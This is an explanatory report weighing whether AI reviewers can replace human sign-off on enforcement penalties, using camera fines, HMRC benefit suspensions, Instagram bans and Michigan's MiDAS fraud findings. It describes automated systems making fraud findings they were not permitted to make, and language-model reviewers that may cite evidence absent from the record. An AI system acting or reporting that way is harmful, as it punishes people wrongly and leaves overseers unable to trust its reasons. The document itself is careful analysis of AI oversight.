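# Can AI review of AI enforcement decisions replace human sign-off?

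## What does a human sign-off on an enforcement decision do?

An enforcement decision imposes a penalty, or removes a benefit, licence, account or right, because someone was found to have broken a rule. Police forces, tax offices and benefit agencies make these decisions, as do private companies when they close a customer's account. Software now does much of the detection and often proposes the penalty. A common safeguard is human sign-off, in which a named person with the power to refuse must approve each decision before it takes effect.

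That safeguard is harder to maintain as the number of cases grows. US agencies often have to police a growing number of firms and products without a matching growth in resources, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, and AI tools let them find more suspected violations at little extra cost. The number of people available to read the resulting files does not grow to match. One response is to add an AI reviewer, a second automated system that checks each decision the first one proposes and then passes it, blocks it or sends it to a person (escalation). Whether an AI reviewer can replace the official depends on what the official's approval does.

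Three everyday cases will come up repeatedly. A driver receives a fine because a roadside camera photographed a phone in her hand. A parent stops receiving Child Benefit because airline records suggest he has left the country. An Instagram user loses an account because of too many violations.

### Where sign-off sits

In the Australian state of Victoria, cameras on trailers photograph every vehicle that passes. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) describes how a photograph can then lead to a fine. Image-recognition software scans each picture and deletes those that show no apparent offence. The rest go to Jenoptik, the contractor that runs the cameras, where several staff members check each image independently and can reject it if they are unsure, for instance because the object in the driver's hand might not be a phone. Victoria Police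 then decides whether the driver committed an offence and whether to issue a notice, which the driver can contest in court. Between July 2023 and September 2025, the cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles and the police issued 188,493 infringements, about six for every thousand vehicles.

The sign-off in this sequence is the police decision. Jenoptik's staff can drop a case, but they cannot fine anyone. The police decide before the notice goes out, so the driver loses nothing if they reject the case.

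Unlike a sign-off, an appeal begins after the penalty is imposed, and only if the person who received it objects. That person must do much of the work of showing the mistake. Drivers who don't notice an error, or who would rather pay than spend a day in court, don't appeal, so the number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the number of wrong fines.

An audit examines the system, usually by checking a sample of decisions after they are made. Queensland runs a similar camera programme, in which a person at the vendor and then the state revenue office review every possible offence before a notice is issued. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists weekly audits and quarterly performance reviews separately from that review, as a way to find faults and report them to the vendor. The most informative kind of audit is the random audit,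 in which people fully re-examine a random sample of decisions to estimate how often the system errs, including errors that nobody contested. It helps people outside the sample only if the agency goes back to their cases.

The benefit case shows that the order of these steps matters. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to families who live in the country, and in 2024 it ran a pilot that matched claimants against Home Office travel data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the Home Office passed on details of claimants whose records suggested an absence of more than 12 weeks, and experienced HMRC staff then looked them up in the payroll tax system. This check removed claimants who were still employed in the UK, 12% of the matches, and they kept their money.

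For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC could not use the experienced staff it had planned on, so it brought in temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, but kept some other early checks. HMRC then opened 23,794 enquiries, in each case suspending payment immediately and writing to ask for evidence of UK residence. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border with Ireland appeared in the data never to have returned. HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases as ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or were dropped at the payroll check.

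A suspension is not yet a finding that anyone broke a rule, though the difference may matter little to a family waiting for the money. People reviewed these files only after the payments had stopped, and the claimant had to supply the evidence. Travellers to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions. HMRC had in effect replaced a check before the penalty with something closer to an appeal. When it restarted in March 2026, it brought back an upfront payroll check and gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before it suspended any payments.

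When a platform bans an account, there may be no human sign-off at all. Meta, which owns Instagram, can permanently ban an account in two ways. It disables accounts automatically once they reach a set threshold of "strikes" for violations, and it can disable an account for a single egregious violation after a case-by-case assessment. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ruled on a permanent ban for the first time in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a case of the second kind. Internal experts had disabled an account with more than 70,000 followers over threats against a journalist, although it was just short of the strike threshold, and the Board agreed with them. But the Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from users who did not understand their own bans or thought them wrong, and many believed that no human had been involved even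 in the appeal.

EU law requires human involvement at the complaint stage. Under the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform must tell the user if it used automated means to make the decision. If the user complains, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The user can also turn to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind either side, or to a court. These provisions on complaints do not require anyone to approve an account closure beforehand. Users seem to want much the same thing. The Next Web (2026) reports that more than 60,000 people signed a petition calling on Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

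### Four functions

**Catching errors** is the easiest function to measure. A reviewer can fail by letting a mistaken decision through (a wrongful pass) or by stopping a correct one (a wrongful block). The payroll check in HMRC's pilot is a clear example of a reviewer adding information that the detecting system lacked. It is harder to say how much damage removing the check did. The share confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, but the National Audit Office warns that the two stages are difficult to compare, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by telephone without documents.

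Sign-off also can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach a human reviewer. Meta left up two posts showing a bullseye over the journalist's face until she complained to employees she happened to know.

**Exercising discretion.** Discretion is the legal power to choose an outcome based on a person's circumstances when the rule does not dictate one. A fine can be factually correct and still be one a sensible officer would not issue. Victoria Police has this power over camera fines, but a strike threshold applied mechanically leaves no room for it. More discretion is not always better. The Oversight Board said that reviewers become robotic and miss signs of harm when rules are too prescriptive, but reach different results on the same facts when they have too much latitude. Reviewers have little discretion if they have only two options. The Board objected that for egregious violations Meta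 could only impose a permanent ban or wait for strikes to add up, with no intermediate penalty.

**A sign-off makes someone answerable.** The affected person, a court or a parliament can question whoever signed. Being answerable may also make decisions more accurate. Victoria Police bears the cost and risk when a driver goes to court, and the Victorian Auditor-General's Office regards this as an incentive to decide accurately. That responsibility falls on an organisation, as it does in Queensland, where each public body remains accountable for the decisions that AI assists. An agency can therefore be answerable without a signature on every fine, which supports the case for dropping signatures. But general responsibility can leave no particular person with the job of thinking a decision through. HMRC never appointed a single senior owner for its travel-data programme, and operational staff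 removed the payroll check without a formal risk assessment.

**A sign-off lets a person refuse a single case or halt the whole line of cases.** HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025, within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, but by then all 23,794 were already open. An official who had to approve each suspension might have noticed the run of Northern Irish travellers sooner, but only with enough time and information to look.

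That condition applies to all four functions. Human review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, calls inserting a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because the human's review is not always meaningful. Staff may simply accept what the machine recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. A nominal reviewer catches few errors and makes few exceptions, but can still be blamed for the decision.

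An AI reviewer therefore has to be tested on four things separately. Meta answers its critics by saying that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. If so, that is a serious point in favour of AI on the first test, but it has no bearing on who may make an exception, who must explain a ban, or who can stop the bans if the tools go wrong.

### Three things "AI review instead of sign-off" can mean

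Under *bulk approval*, the AI reviewer checks every case and an official then approves the results in batches. Each decision still has a human name on it, and the official formally has the power to refuse. But most of what the official knows about any single case comes from the AI reviewer's report.

Under *review by exception*, the AI reviewer approves most decisions without human sign-off, and people see only the cases it escalates. This may be a sensible use of scarce staff, since they spend their time on cases where the AI reviewer has low confidence. But a wrong decision that looks ordinary takes effect without a person seeing it. In practice, whoever sets the escalation rules also decides whose circumstances a person will consider.

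Under *full substitution*, the AI reviewer passes or blocks each decision, and no person sees a decision before it takes effect. People are involved only through later appeals and audits, or by switching the system off. The final step of Meta's strike threshold resembles this, even if people judged some of the earlier strikes.

The software behind the Australian cameras disposes of nearly all the pictures alone, but only in the driver's favour. In Queensland in 2024 it cut the number of assessments that needed human review at the vendor by 98.7%, to 2.7 million. When it wrongly discards a picture, an offender escapes a fine. Both states keep people involved in every decision that goes against the driver, whereas review by exception and full substitution would hand those decisions over to software.

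### A million penalties

We can compare these arrangements using invented figures. Suppose a system proposes 1,000,000 penalties a year and 5% of them, or 50,000, are wrong. At ten minutes a case, human review of every case would take about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly 100 reviewers working 1,650 hours each.

Nineteen out of every twenty files in this example are in order, so errors take a long time to find. Even reviewers who caught every error would spend about three hours and twenty minutes reading for each wrongful penalty they stopped. They could also block correct penalties, and doing so in 1% of the 950,000 correct cases would let 9,500 people escape penalties they should have received.

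The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a case takes one minute instead of ten, ten reviewers are enough. In Queensland, 2.7 million assessments went to human review, which suggests that volume alone does not rule out human review when the evidence is a photograph, but a family's residence history takes longer to judge. The 5% figure is just as uncertain, because more than half of the claims HMRC suspended in its first rollout turned out to be eligible.

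One official who spent the entire working year on bulk approval of the million penalties would have just under six seconds for each. Ten officials sharing the work would have about a minute per penalty.

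## How well does human sign-off work when there are too many cases?

The Queensland Audit Office published how many cases passed each stage of review in the state's phone and seatbelt camera programme in 2024. The software made 208.4 million assessments, sometimes more than one per photograph because it looks for both phones and unfastened seatbelts. It sent 2.7 million of them to reviewers at the vendor, who referred 137,000 possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people look at each one. The office issued 114,000 fines.

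People rejected most of what the software flagged. The vendor did not pass on roughly 95% of the flagged cases, and about 17% of those that reached the revenue office did not end in a fine. These shares are approximate because the audit office rounded its figures and included fines that the state later withdrew. If every flag had led to a fine, Queensland would have issued more than twenty times as many fines as it did.

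The vendor's rejection rate is high partly because the software is deliberately set to flag generously. The audit office explains that the large number of human reviews lets people check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves. A stricter setting would flag fewer innocent drivers but miss more offenders, so 95% is not the error rate Queensland would see if it let the software issue fines alone. The task also suits human reviewers, because nearly all the evidence is in the picture and someone who has to reject nineteen pictures in twenty can't just approve everything.

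The counts don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. Reviewers reject a high share of cases, but they may not always reject the right ones. The transport department's weekly audits compare the software's results with human assessments, so they can't expose a mistake that both make. The audit office found that the department still had to assess whether its safeguards, including human review, were complete and effective. In February 2025 a member of parliament asked the transport minister for the software's error rates, the share of fines that drivers contested successfully, and the rules that revenue officers apply when they judge a picture. The minister's answer, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), gives none of these and refers the matter to the Treasurer.

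In neighbouring New South Wales, human reviewers rejected more than 15% of the seatbelt offences that the software detected, according to the motoring outlet WhichCar. The state's transport agency has nonetheless proposed to drop the human check and send penalty notices directly from the software's detections. If the reviewers' rejections are usually right and the software stays the same, about one detection in seven would become a wrongful fine. Existing checks also fail to catch some errors. Western Australia, which uses a similar system, has withdrawn over 2,000 of more than 53,000 fines because they were issued incorrectly.

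### Michigan's fraud findings

Unemployment fraud is much harder to judge than a photograph, because it depends on what someone earned in a given week and whether they meant to deceive. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide many such cases alone. MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that it was also meant to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff.

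MiDAS followed fixed rules, and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The judge's December 2020 ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, describes how it worked. When the system found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a worker had claimed, it sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire. Workers had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. The software could not determine intent, but if a worker missed the deadline, it recorded that they had knowingly deceived the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the worker said the mistake was innocent.

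The system usually made its findings at night and then sent out notices. A worker who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for the overpaid benefits, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the worker did not pay, MiDAS had tax authorities send the worker's refunds to the agency, which then took part of the worker's wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The following May, an agency examiner opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She said she never saw it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. A year later, the agency used MiDAS to find that she had committed fraud, because she had not replied. The agency billed her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

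A lawyer who led the agency's policy unit testified to having advised against the fraud decision trees, without effect, according to the court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Staff did get the automatic fraud findings stopped, but only after 22 months. The director switched them off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor wrote that an automated system is not allowed to make such findings.

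#### What the reviews found

The agency then reviewed its findings in stages, and the published figures are easy to confuse. The first review, in 2016, covered decisions that the computer had made alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind the widely reported 93% error rate. Of 53,633 flagged cases, the state had re-examined 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965.

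In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned to cases that the computer had identified but that staff had also had some part in. By May it had reversed nearly half of those it had reviewed, according to its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency published the final count in August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The count covered every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

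| Review | Who made the decision | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Interim, May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

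Overall, 43,928 of 62,784 cases (70%) were reversed, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

The final figures probably include the cases from the earlier rounds, which would make the different rates consistent. If so, the agency reversed about 74% of the computer-only cases it added after the first review, which lowered the computer-only rate from 93% to 85%. By the same arithmetic, it reversed about 38% of the staff-involved cases it added after May 2017.

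The sizes of the groups are harder to reconcile. In May 2017 the agency reported roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but in August it counted 22,589, along with 40,195 computer-only cases. It may have reclassified some cases in between. The line between the groups was also unclear. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, another worker who sued, an agency witness concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the system's log showed "batch", its label for an automatic step, beside decisions that the system had completed within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

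Some workers still owed money after a reversal. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% therefore measures how often the finding of fraud, which multiplied the debt, was wrong or unproven.

The agency counted 4,955 appealed cases from the period and 62,784 uncontested ones. An official who judged MiDAS by its appeals would therefore have seen about 7% of the cases.

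#### Averaged wages

The May 2017 progress report also gives the reasons why findings with staff involvement were reversed. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter.

Averaging a worker's earnings over a quarter can make an honest benefits claim look fraudulent. Suppose a worker earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Her employer reports only the quarterly total. If the agency spreads it evenly over 13 weeks, she appears to have earned $600 every week and to have concealed that income in the seven weeks when she truthfully reported having no work.

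A staff member could read that file carefully and still approve the finding, because the total is right and the weeks overlap. The error is in the averaging that connects them, and finding it requires a weekly breakdown from the employer or a conversation with the worker. A consulting firm had recommended the averaging for cases where the employer did not respond and the worker gave no credible figures.

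Another 15% of the reversals were based on new information from the claimant, and 7.5% on information that reached the agency after its original decision. Only 5% were cases with no overpayment at all. Reading the case files more carefully would have prevented few of these errors.

The averaging also makes the error rate harder to interpret. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging, and the agency then reversed findings based on it unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. Some of the reversed findings may have been correct but impossible to prove.

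#### Did the staff make a difference?

The drop from 85% to 44% may not be due to human review, because the two groups of cases differed in other ways. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random. The cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). People the agency can reach have more evidence in their files, and they are likely to differ from people who have moved house and never see the questionnaire.

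The staff were not an independent check either. They could make fraud findings themselves, but the court found that they used the same decision trees as the computer, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

The review also understates the staff's work, because it covered only cases that ended in a penalty and so left out every flagged case that an investigator dropped. Suppose 850 of 1,000 flagged cases were wrong, the same proportion as among the computer-only findings. To bring the error rate down to 44%, staff would have had to drop about 732 of the 850 errors while keeping every correct finding, which would be an excellent record. But if the cases sent to staff were better to begin with, and only 500 in 1,000 were wrong, staff would have reached the same 44% by dropping just 107 errors.

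The Michigan figures are therefore consistent with reviewers catching either six in seven errors or one in five. They do show that about 9,900 fraud findings handled by staff were overturned when re-examined. To measure the effect of the staff, the agency would have had to send them a random selection of flagged cases and re-examine the results, including the cases they dropped.

### Automation bias in experiments

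In experiments, researchers know the right answer and decide who sees the machine's advice, so they can measure how the advice affects people's decisions, which Michigan did not do. People in these experiments sometimes follow bad advice, but how often they do so varies greatly with who they are and what task they are doing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the general public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants identified an object, then received advice, sometimes from an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone switched from their own answer to follow wrong AI advice. The rate was 9.0% in the general public (143 instances) and 3.9% at West Point (20 instances).

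Those rates are fairly low, but people in the experiment had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. An official who opens a file with a proposed penalty at the top has no earlier answer to defend. The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they overlook problems that the system does not flag.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably. The first result matters for enforcement because approving a penalty often takes one click, while refusing it means writing an explanation.

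Other studies find little or no automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and three more with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker effects. Paid online participants gain by finishing quickly, so the survey suggests that much of the measured bias arises because participants have no incentive to review properly.

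This is encouraging for sign-off by experienced officials with reasonable workloads. It is less encouraging for high-volume review, where officials may know the subject as well as the experts in those studies but have as much reason to hurry as the online workers. HMRC's temporary staff had reason to hurry and also lacked some of that knowledge.

Measures of automation bias can also mislead. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendations. But frequent agreement is a fault only if the recommendations are wrong. If 95 of 100 recommendations are right, an ideal reviewer agrees with those 95.

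*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies comparing people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was more accurate than the person. Combining them helped where the AI was no better than the person. This suggests that a human check could reduce accuracy as AI systems improve.

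However, the result does not fully apply to sign-off. In many decision tasks, a person with AI advice can change a right answer to a wrong one in either direction, but an official who can only approve or refuse a penalty cannot create a wrongful one that the system did not propose. Poor human review costs money and lets some offenders go, but it does not result in more innocent people being punished than no review would, unless the agency lets the system propose penalties on weaker evidence because it relies on the reviewers.

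### Can a human check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight. As Wilson and colleagues present his argument, oversight rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and this assumption is rarely examined. Green finds no empirical evidence that the rules improve decisions. He argues that they make flawed systems easier to adopt, because agencies can answer objections by promising a human check. When a system then does harm, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. On this view, human oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

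Wilson and colleagues call a related practice humanwashing, after greenwashing. They object to the phrase "human in the loop", which they think suggests control where there may be none. The phrase can mean that a person receives information and sends back instructions, as in a robot's control loop, or only that she is kept informed, like a colleague who is kept "in the loop" about a project but isn't expected to act. A firm can use the phrase in the second sense and let customers assume the first. They propose asking what effect the human is supposed to have on the decision, and whether anyone has shown that the human has that effect.

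Defendants can point to a human role in decisions to try to avoid liability. In the Michigan litigation, two contractors that had worked on MiDAS asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the computer had not decided the plaintiffs' claims entirely by itself. The judge rejected this argument because staff had applied the same rules as the computer, and a claimant's silence led to a fraud finding either way. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of the human checks behind some of Uber's driver dismissals.

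Green makes a strong case against oversight that nobody has specified or tested, but a weaker one for removing people. Michigan's computer-only findings fared worse than those with staff involvement, though the comparison can't show why, and Queensland's reviewers stop far more cases than they approve. Green's point about blame-shifting also applies to AI review, because an agency could just as easily defend a flawed system by saying that a second AI had checked every decision. That assurance is worth no more than a nominal signature unless someone measures what the AI reviewer catches.

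### What would make the check real

Supporters of human sign-off can reply that Green has described bad review, and that agencies know how to do it better. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability, all of which an agency can change.

Reviewers first need time and information. HMRC's payroll check depended on a second database, and in Michigan, employers and claimants held much of the missing evidence. After 2015, the Michigan agency had trained staff make all fraud findings and contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information. This addresses the cause of many of the errors, but it takes far longer than reading a file.

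Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the system without penalty. Michigan's consulting firm had advised against fully automatic findings and proposed that an examiner review each recommended decision. If the examiner disagreed, however, the case would go on hold until a manager approved. An examiner with a long queue would soon learn that agreeing was quicker. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive, though these staff were arguably exercising discretion.

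A lawsuit against the US health insurer Humana alleges much cruder pressure. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025), the plaintiffs say the company disciplines and dismisses staff who depart from the output of an algorithm called nH Predict. If the allegations are true, the staff's formal power to disagree with the algorithm was of little use.

Another remedy is to require written reasons. A reviewer who must note which piece of evidence supports a penalty has to look for it, and a court or an auditor can later see what the reviewer relied on. The requirement should apply to approvals as well as refusals. Otherwise disagreeing is harder than agreeing, which was the mistake in the Michigan proposal. But under time pressure people will paste in the same sentence, and an AI system can now write a plausible reason for any decision in seconds.

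#### Override rates

An agency can also monitor how often reviewers override the system. A very low override rate is a common warning sign that review is nominal. Charette cites the judge and scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's description of an automated system that rated the disabilities of US military veterans. The system made 1.4 million assessments and awarded significantly more than human raters would have approved, but people overrode only 2% of the assessments.

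That example is persuasive because there was separate evidence that the ratings were inaccurate. The override rate alone is much weaker evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. In the example of a million proposed penalties, of which 50,000 are wrong, an override rate of 2% means that reviewers stopped 20,000 penalties. All of those could be errors, in which case the reviewers caught 40% of the wrong penalties. But reviewers who rejected one penalty in fifty at random would have the same override rate, and they would stop only about 1,000 wrong penalties along with about 19,000 correct ones.

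An override rate should be compared with the error rate found in a random audit. Suppose there are a million proposals and the audit shows that 5% are wrong, but reviewers refuse only one in a thousand. They can have caught at most 1,000 of the 50,000 errors, so the review is little more than a formality. A high override rate does not show that review works, because reviewers may be refusing the wrong cases. A target for overrides would do more harm than good, since reviewers could meet it by refusing cases at random.

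By this standard, the public record is incomplete. Queensland publishes its rejection counts but no error rate for the fines it issued. Michigan eventually produced something like an error rate for its penalties, but no count of the cases its investigators dropped. An agency needs both figures whether it wants to judge if its reviewers are worth keeping or to replace them with AI.

### Twenty seconds a case

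The earlier estimate of about 100 reviewers for a million penalties assumed ten minutes per case. At twenty seconds per case, the same work would take about 5,600 hours a year, or three or four people. No large agency could plausibly say it cannot afford that. For camera fines, twenty seconds may well be enough for most pictures. Queensland's 2.7 million vendor reviews would need only nine full-time staff at that speed, or eighteen if two people looked at every picture.

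In twenty seconds, a reviewer of a benefit decision can see that the name matches and the form is complete, but cannot search a second database or make a telephone call. The reviewer also has no time to exercise discretion, because that would usually require asking about the person's circumstances, which are rarely in the file.

Suppose that 72% of Michigan's 50,000 wrongful penalties came from a fault that the case file does not reveal, like the averaged wages. Three or four reviewers who caught all the remaining errors would stop 14,000 wrongful penalties. That would take about 24 minutes of work per error, far less than the three hours and twenty minutes in the ten-minute review. But 36,000 people would still receive wrongful penalties that a human had signed off.

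Hiring more people to read the same files would not help those 36,000. Contacting all of the million people might, but it would be very expensive. The cheapest remedy is for someone to question the averaging rule, as the US Department of Labor eventually did in Michigan. A reviewer with twenty seconds per case doesn't have time to do that and can't compare cases.

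## How does an AI reviewer check a decision, and how accurate is it?

Unlike a hurried official, an AI reviewer could read a case file in seconds, and an agency could run it on every file and compare the results. If thousands of proposed fraud penalties all rest on averaged wages, as they did in Michigan, a program that reads them all has at least a chance of flagging the pattern. That chance depends on what the agency gives the reviewer and how the reviewer works.

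### From case file to verdict

In HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions, for example, an AI reviewer placed between the data match and the suspension would receive the proposed decision (stop this family's payments), the evidence (a flight out of the country and no recorded return) and the rule (claimants must live in the UK). HMRC could also let it query other records, such as the payroll tax system. That access may be the most important part of the design, as it was for HMRC's original payroll check.

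The reviewer checks that the evidence supports the facts behind the decision, for instance that the travel record belongs to this claimant and contains no return journey. It then compares those facts with the rule. A good reviewer would also look for reasons to doubt the evidence. For example, a claimant who flew out of Belfast may have come home across the land border. Finally, the reviewer returns a verdict (pass, block or escalate), usually with a score and sometimes with written reasons. The agency sets the passing score in advance.

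The simplest design is a fixed rule engine, which applies conditions written by staff. For example, one condition might block a suspension if the claimant still has a UK job. The engine always gives the same answer for the same case, and its reason is the condition that the case met. But it finds only the faults that someone thought of in advance. A rule about the Irish border could have spared families in Northern Ireland, but no one wrote one. MiDAS was also a rule engine, and a second engine with the same rules would have approved the same mistakes.

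Developers train a classifier on thousands of past cases, each marked as right or wrong, and it learns which features go with the wrong ones, so nobody has to define the errors in advance. If suspensions of people who flew from Belfast often turned out to be mistakes, it will give the next one a high risk score without any rule about borders. But a new scheme has no past cases to train on, and an old scheme's past cases may differ from current ones. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may judge claims involving long Covid badly. A risk score is also hard for a claimant to argue with, because it doesn't identify what is wrong.

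A language model can read material that doesn't fit into a form, such as a claimant's letter explaining why she was abroad. The agency gives it the file and the text of the rule and asks whether the evidence supports the decision. The model returns a verdict with written reasons. Caputo warns that in those reasons the model can cite evidence that isn't in the record, or factors that didn't determine the result. He suggests requiring specific citations, checking them against the record, and testing whether the stated factors match how the system behaves in similar cases. An agency could, for instance, remove a payroll record from a file and see whether the verdict changes. He also thinks human officials make more incorrect statements than people expect, and that language models should be compared with them.

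Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Across five identical runs of one set-up, with the model's randomness setting at zero, about 5% of the questions changed topic at least once. The figure may be lower in enforcement, because passing or blocking a penalty is a simpler choice than picking one of 21 topics. But some people's penalties would still depend on which run the agency used.

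An agency can also have a panel of models vote on each case, but it then has to choose how many objections stop a penalty. If one objection is enough, the panel will catch more wrong penalties than it would by majority vote, but it will also stop more correct ones. The panel adds little over a single model if its members make the same mistakes.

### The argument for checking everything

Caputo argues that agencies make millions of individual decisions a year, and that most escape outside scrutiny because there are too few people to review them. AI systems are easy to copy, so an AI overseer could check every case. It could compare decisions across officials to find inconsistency, track changes over time, and pick out the cases that a person should see. People would concentrate on the hard cases and on setting the rules. Caputo accepts that we might prefer human oversight on other grounds,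 but argues that "the alternative here is often not human review but no review".

He also argues that AI systems are easier to correct than officials, because a correction to a system that handles every case affects everyone. If one of several thousand officials has an odd bias, overturning one of that official's decisions on appeal does little for anyone else. But a mistake in a system that handles every case also affects everyone, as Michigan's averaging rule showed.

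The case for an AI reviewer depends on what it would replace. Almost any competent check would have improved on the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone. Queensland's reviewers already reject most of what the software flags, so an AI reviewer would have to do better than them. In the intermediate case, where an official's review is only nominal, an AI reviewer may well catch more errors than the official, but the agency would also lose whatever else the official's signature provided.

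The argument also assumes that checking a decision takes less work than making it. Caputo thinks this is generally true, and says his proposal fails if the work of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems. The assumption is plausible for checking a photograph. In Michigan, however, disproving an accusation that took seconds to make required a weekly wage breakdown from the employer. An AI reviewer could send the request for that breakdown automatically, but an employer would still have to answer it.

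Caputo is writing partly about the future. He calls the technology nascent and acknowledges that AI oversight may introduce its own errors and biases.

### AI that checks people

Some of the best-described systems check the work of people. The US Social Security Administration's Insight tool, for example, reads judges' draft decisions on disability benefits. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, explain that Insight combines rules drawn from the agency's policies with a trained text classifier. For instance, it extracts the claimant's impairments from the draft and checks whether they are consistent with the official description of a job. If not, it flags the inconsistency and the judge decides what to do.

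Early results suggested that Insight shortened processing times and reduced the number of drafts sent back because of errors. These results come from actual use, but they don't include an error rate. Staff chose whether to use the tool, so its users may have been more careful to begin with. Counting returned drafts also leaves out errors that the next reader missed.

Michigan now uses AI to re-read food assistance cases, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state's health and human services department can review only a relatively small number of cases by hand. Its chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool, which uses Google's Vertex AI platform, could in ideal conditions scan every case before the money goes out and direct staff to those most likely to contain an error. A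 spokesperson said that eligibility staff use the tools to flag discrepancies and remain responsible for all decisions.

This is close to what Caputo has in mind, because most cases would otherwise have had no second reading. But the department gave no accuracy figures. Knezek also first said the tool looks for payment errors, then said it looks for fraud, and MiDAS had penalised thousands of people by treating errors as fraud. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, told Michigan Advance that fraud is rare, so developers have little data for building a detector, and the detectors they build make many mistakes, both missing fraud and flagging people who committed none.

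Good results from these systems would not necessarily carry over to AI that checks AI. A judge has still heard the case when Insight misses an error in a draft, but when an AI reviewer misses an error in an automated penalty, it may be that no person has considered the case. Errors also tend to vary between people, whereas an automated system can repeat the same error thousands of times. Repetition could make the error easier to find if the reviewer compares cases, but a single weakness in the reviewer could also let every instance through.

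### Meta's second opinions

Meta comes closer to having AI check AI. In January 2025 it announced that it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some content before acting against it. According to TechRound, the models also removed posts from human review queues when they classified them as harmless with high confidence. A mistake in this second role leaves a harmful post online but doesn't penalise its author.

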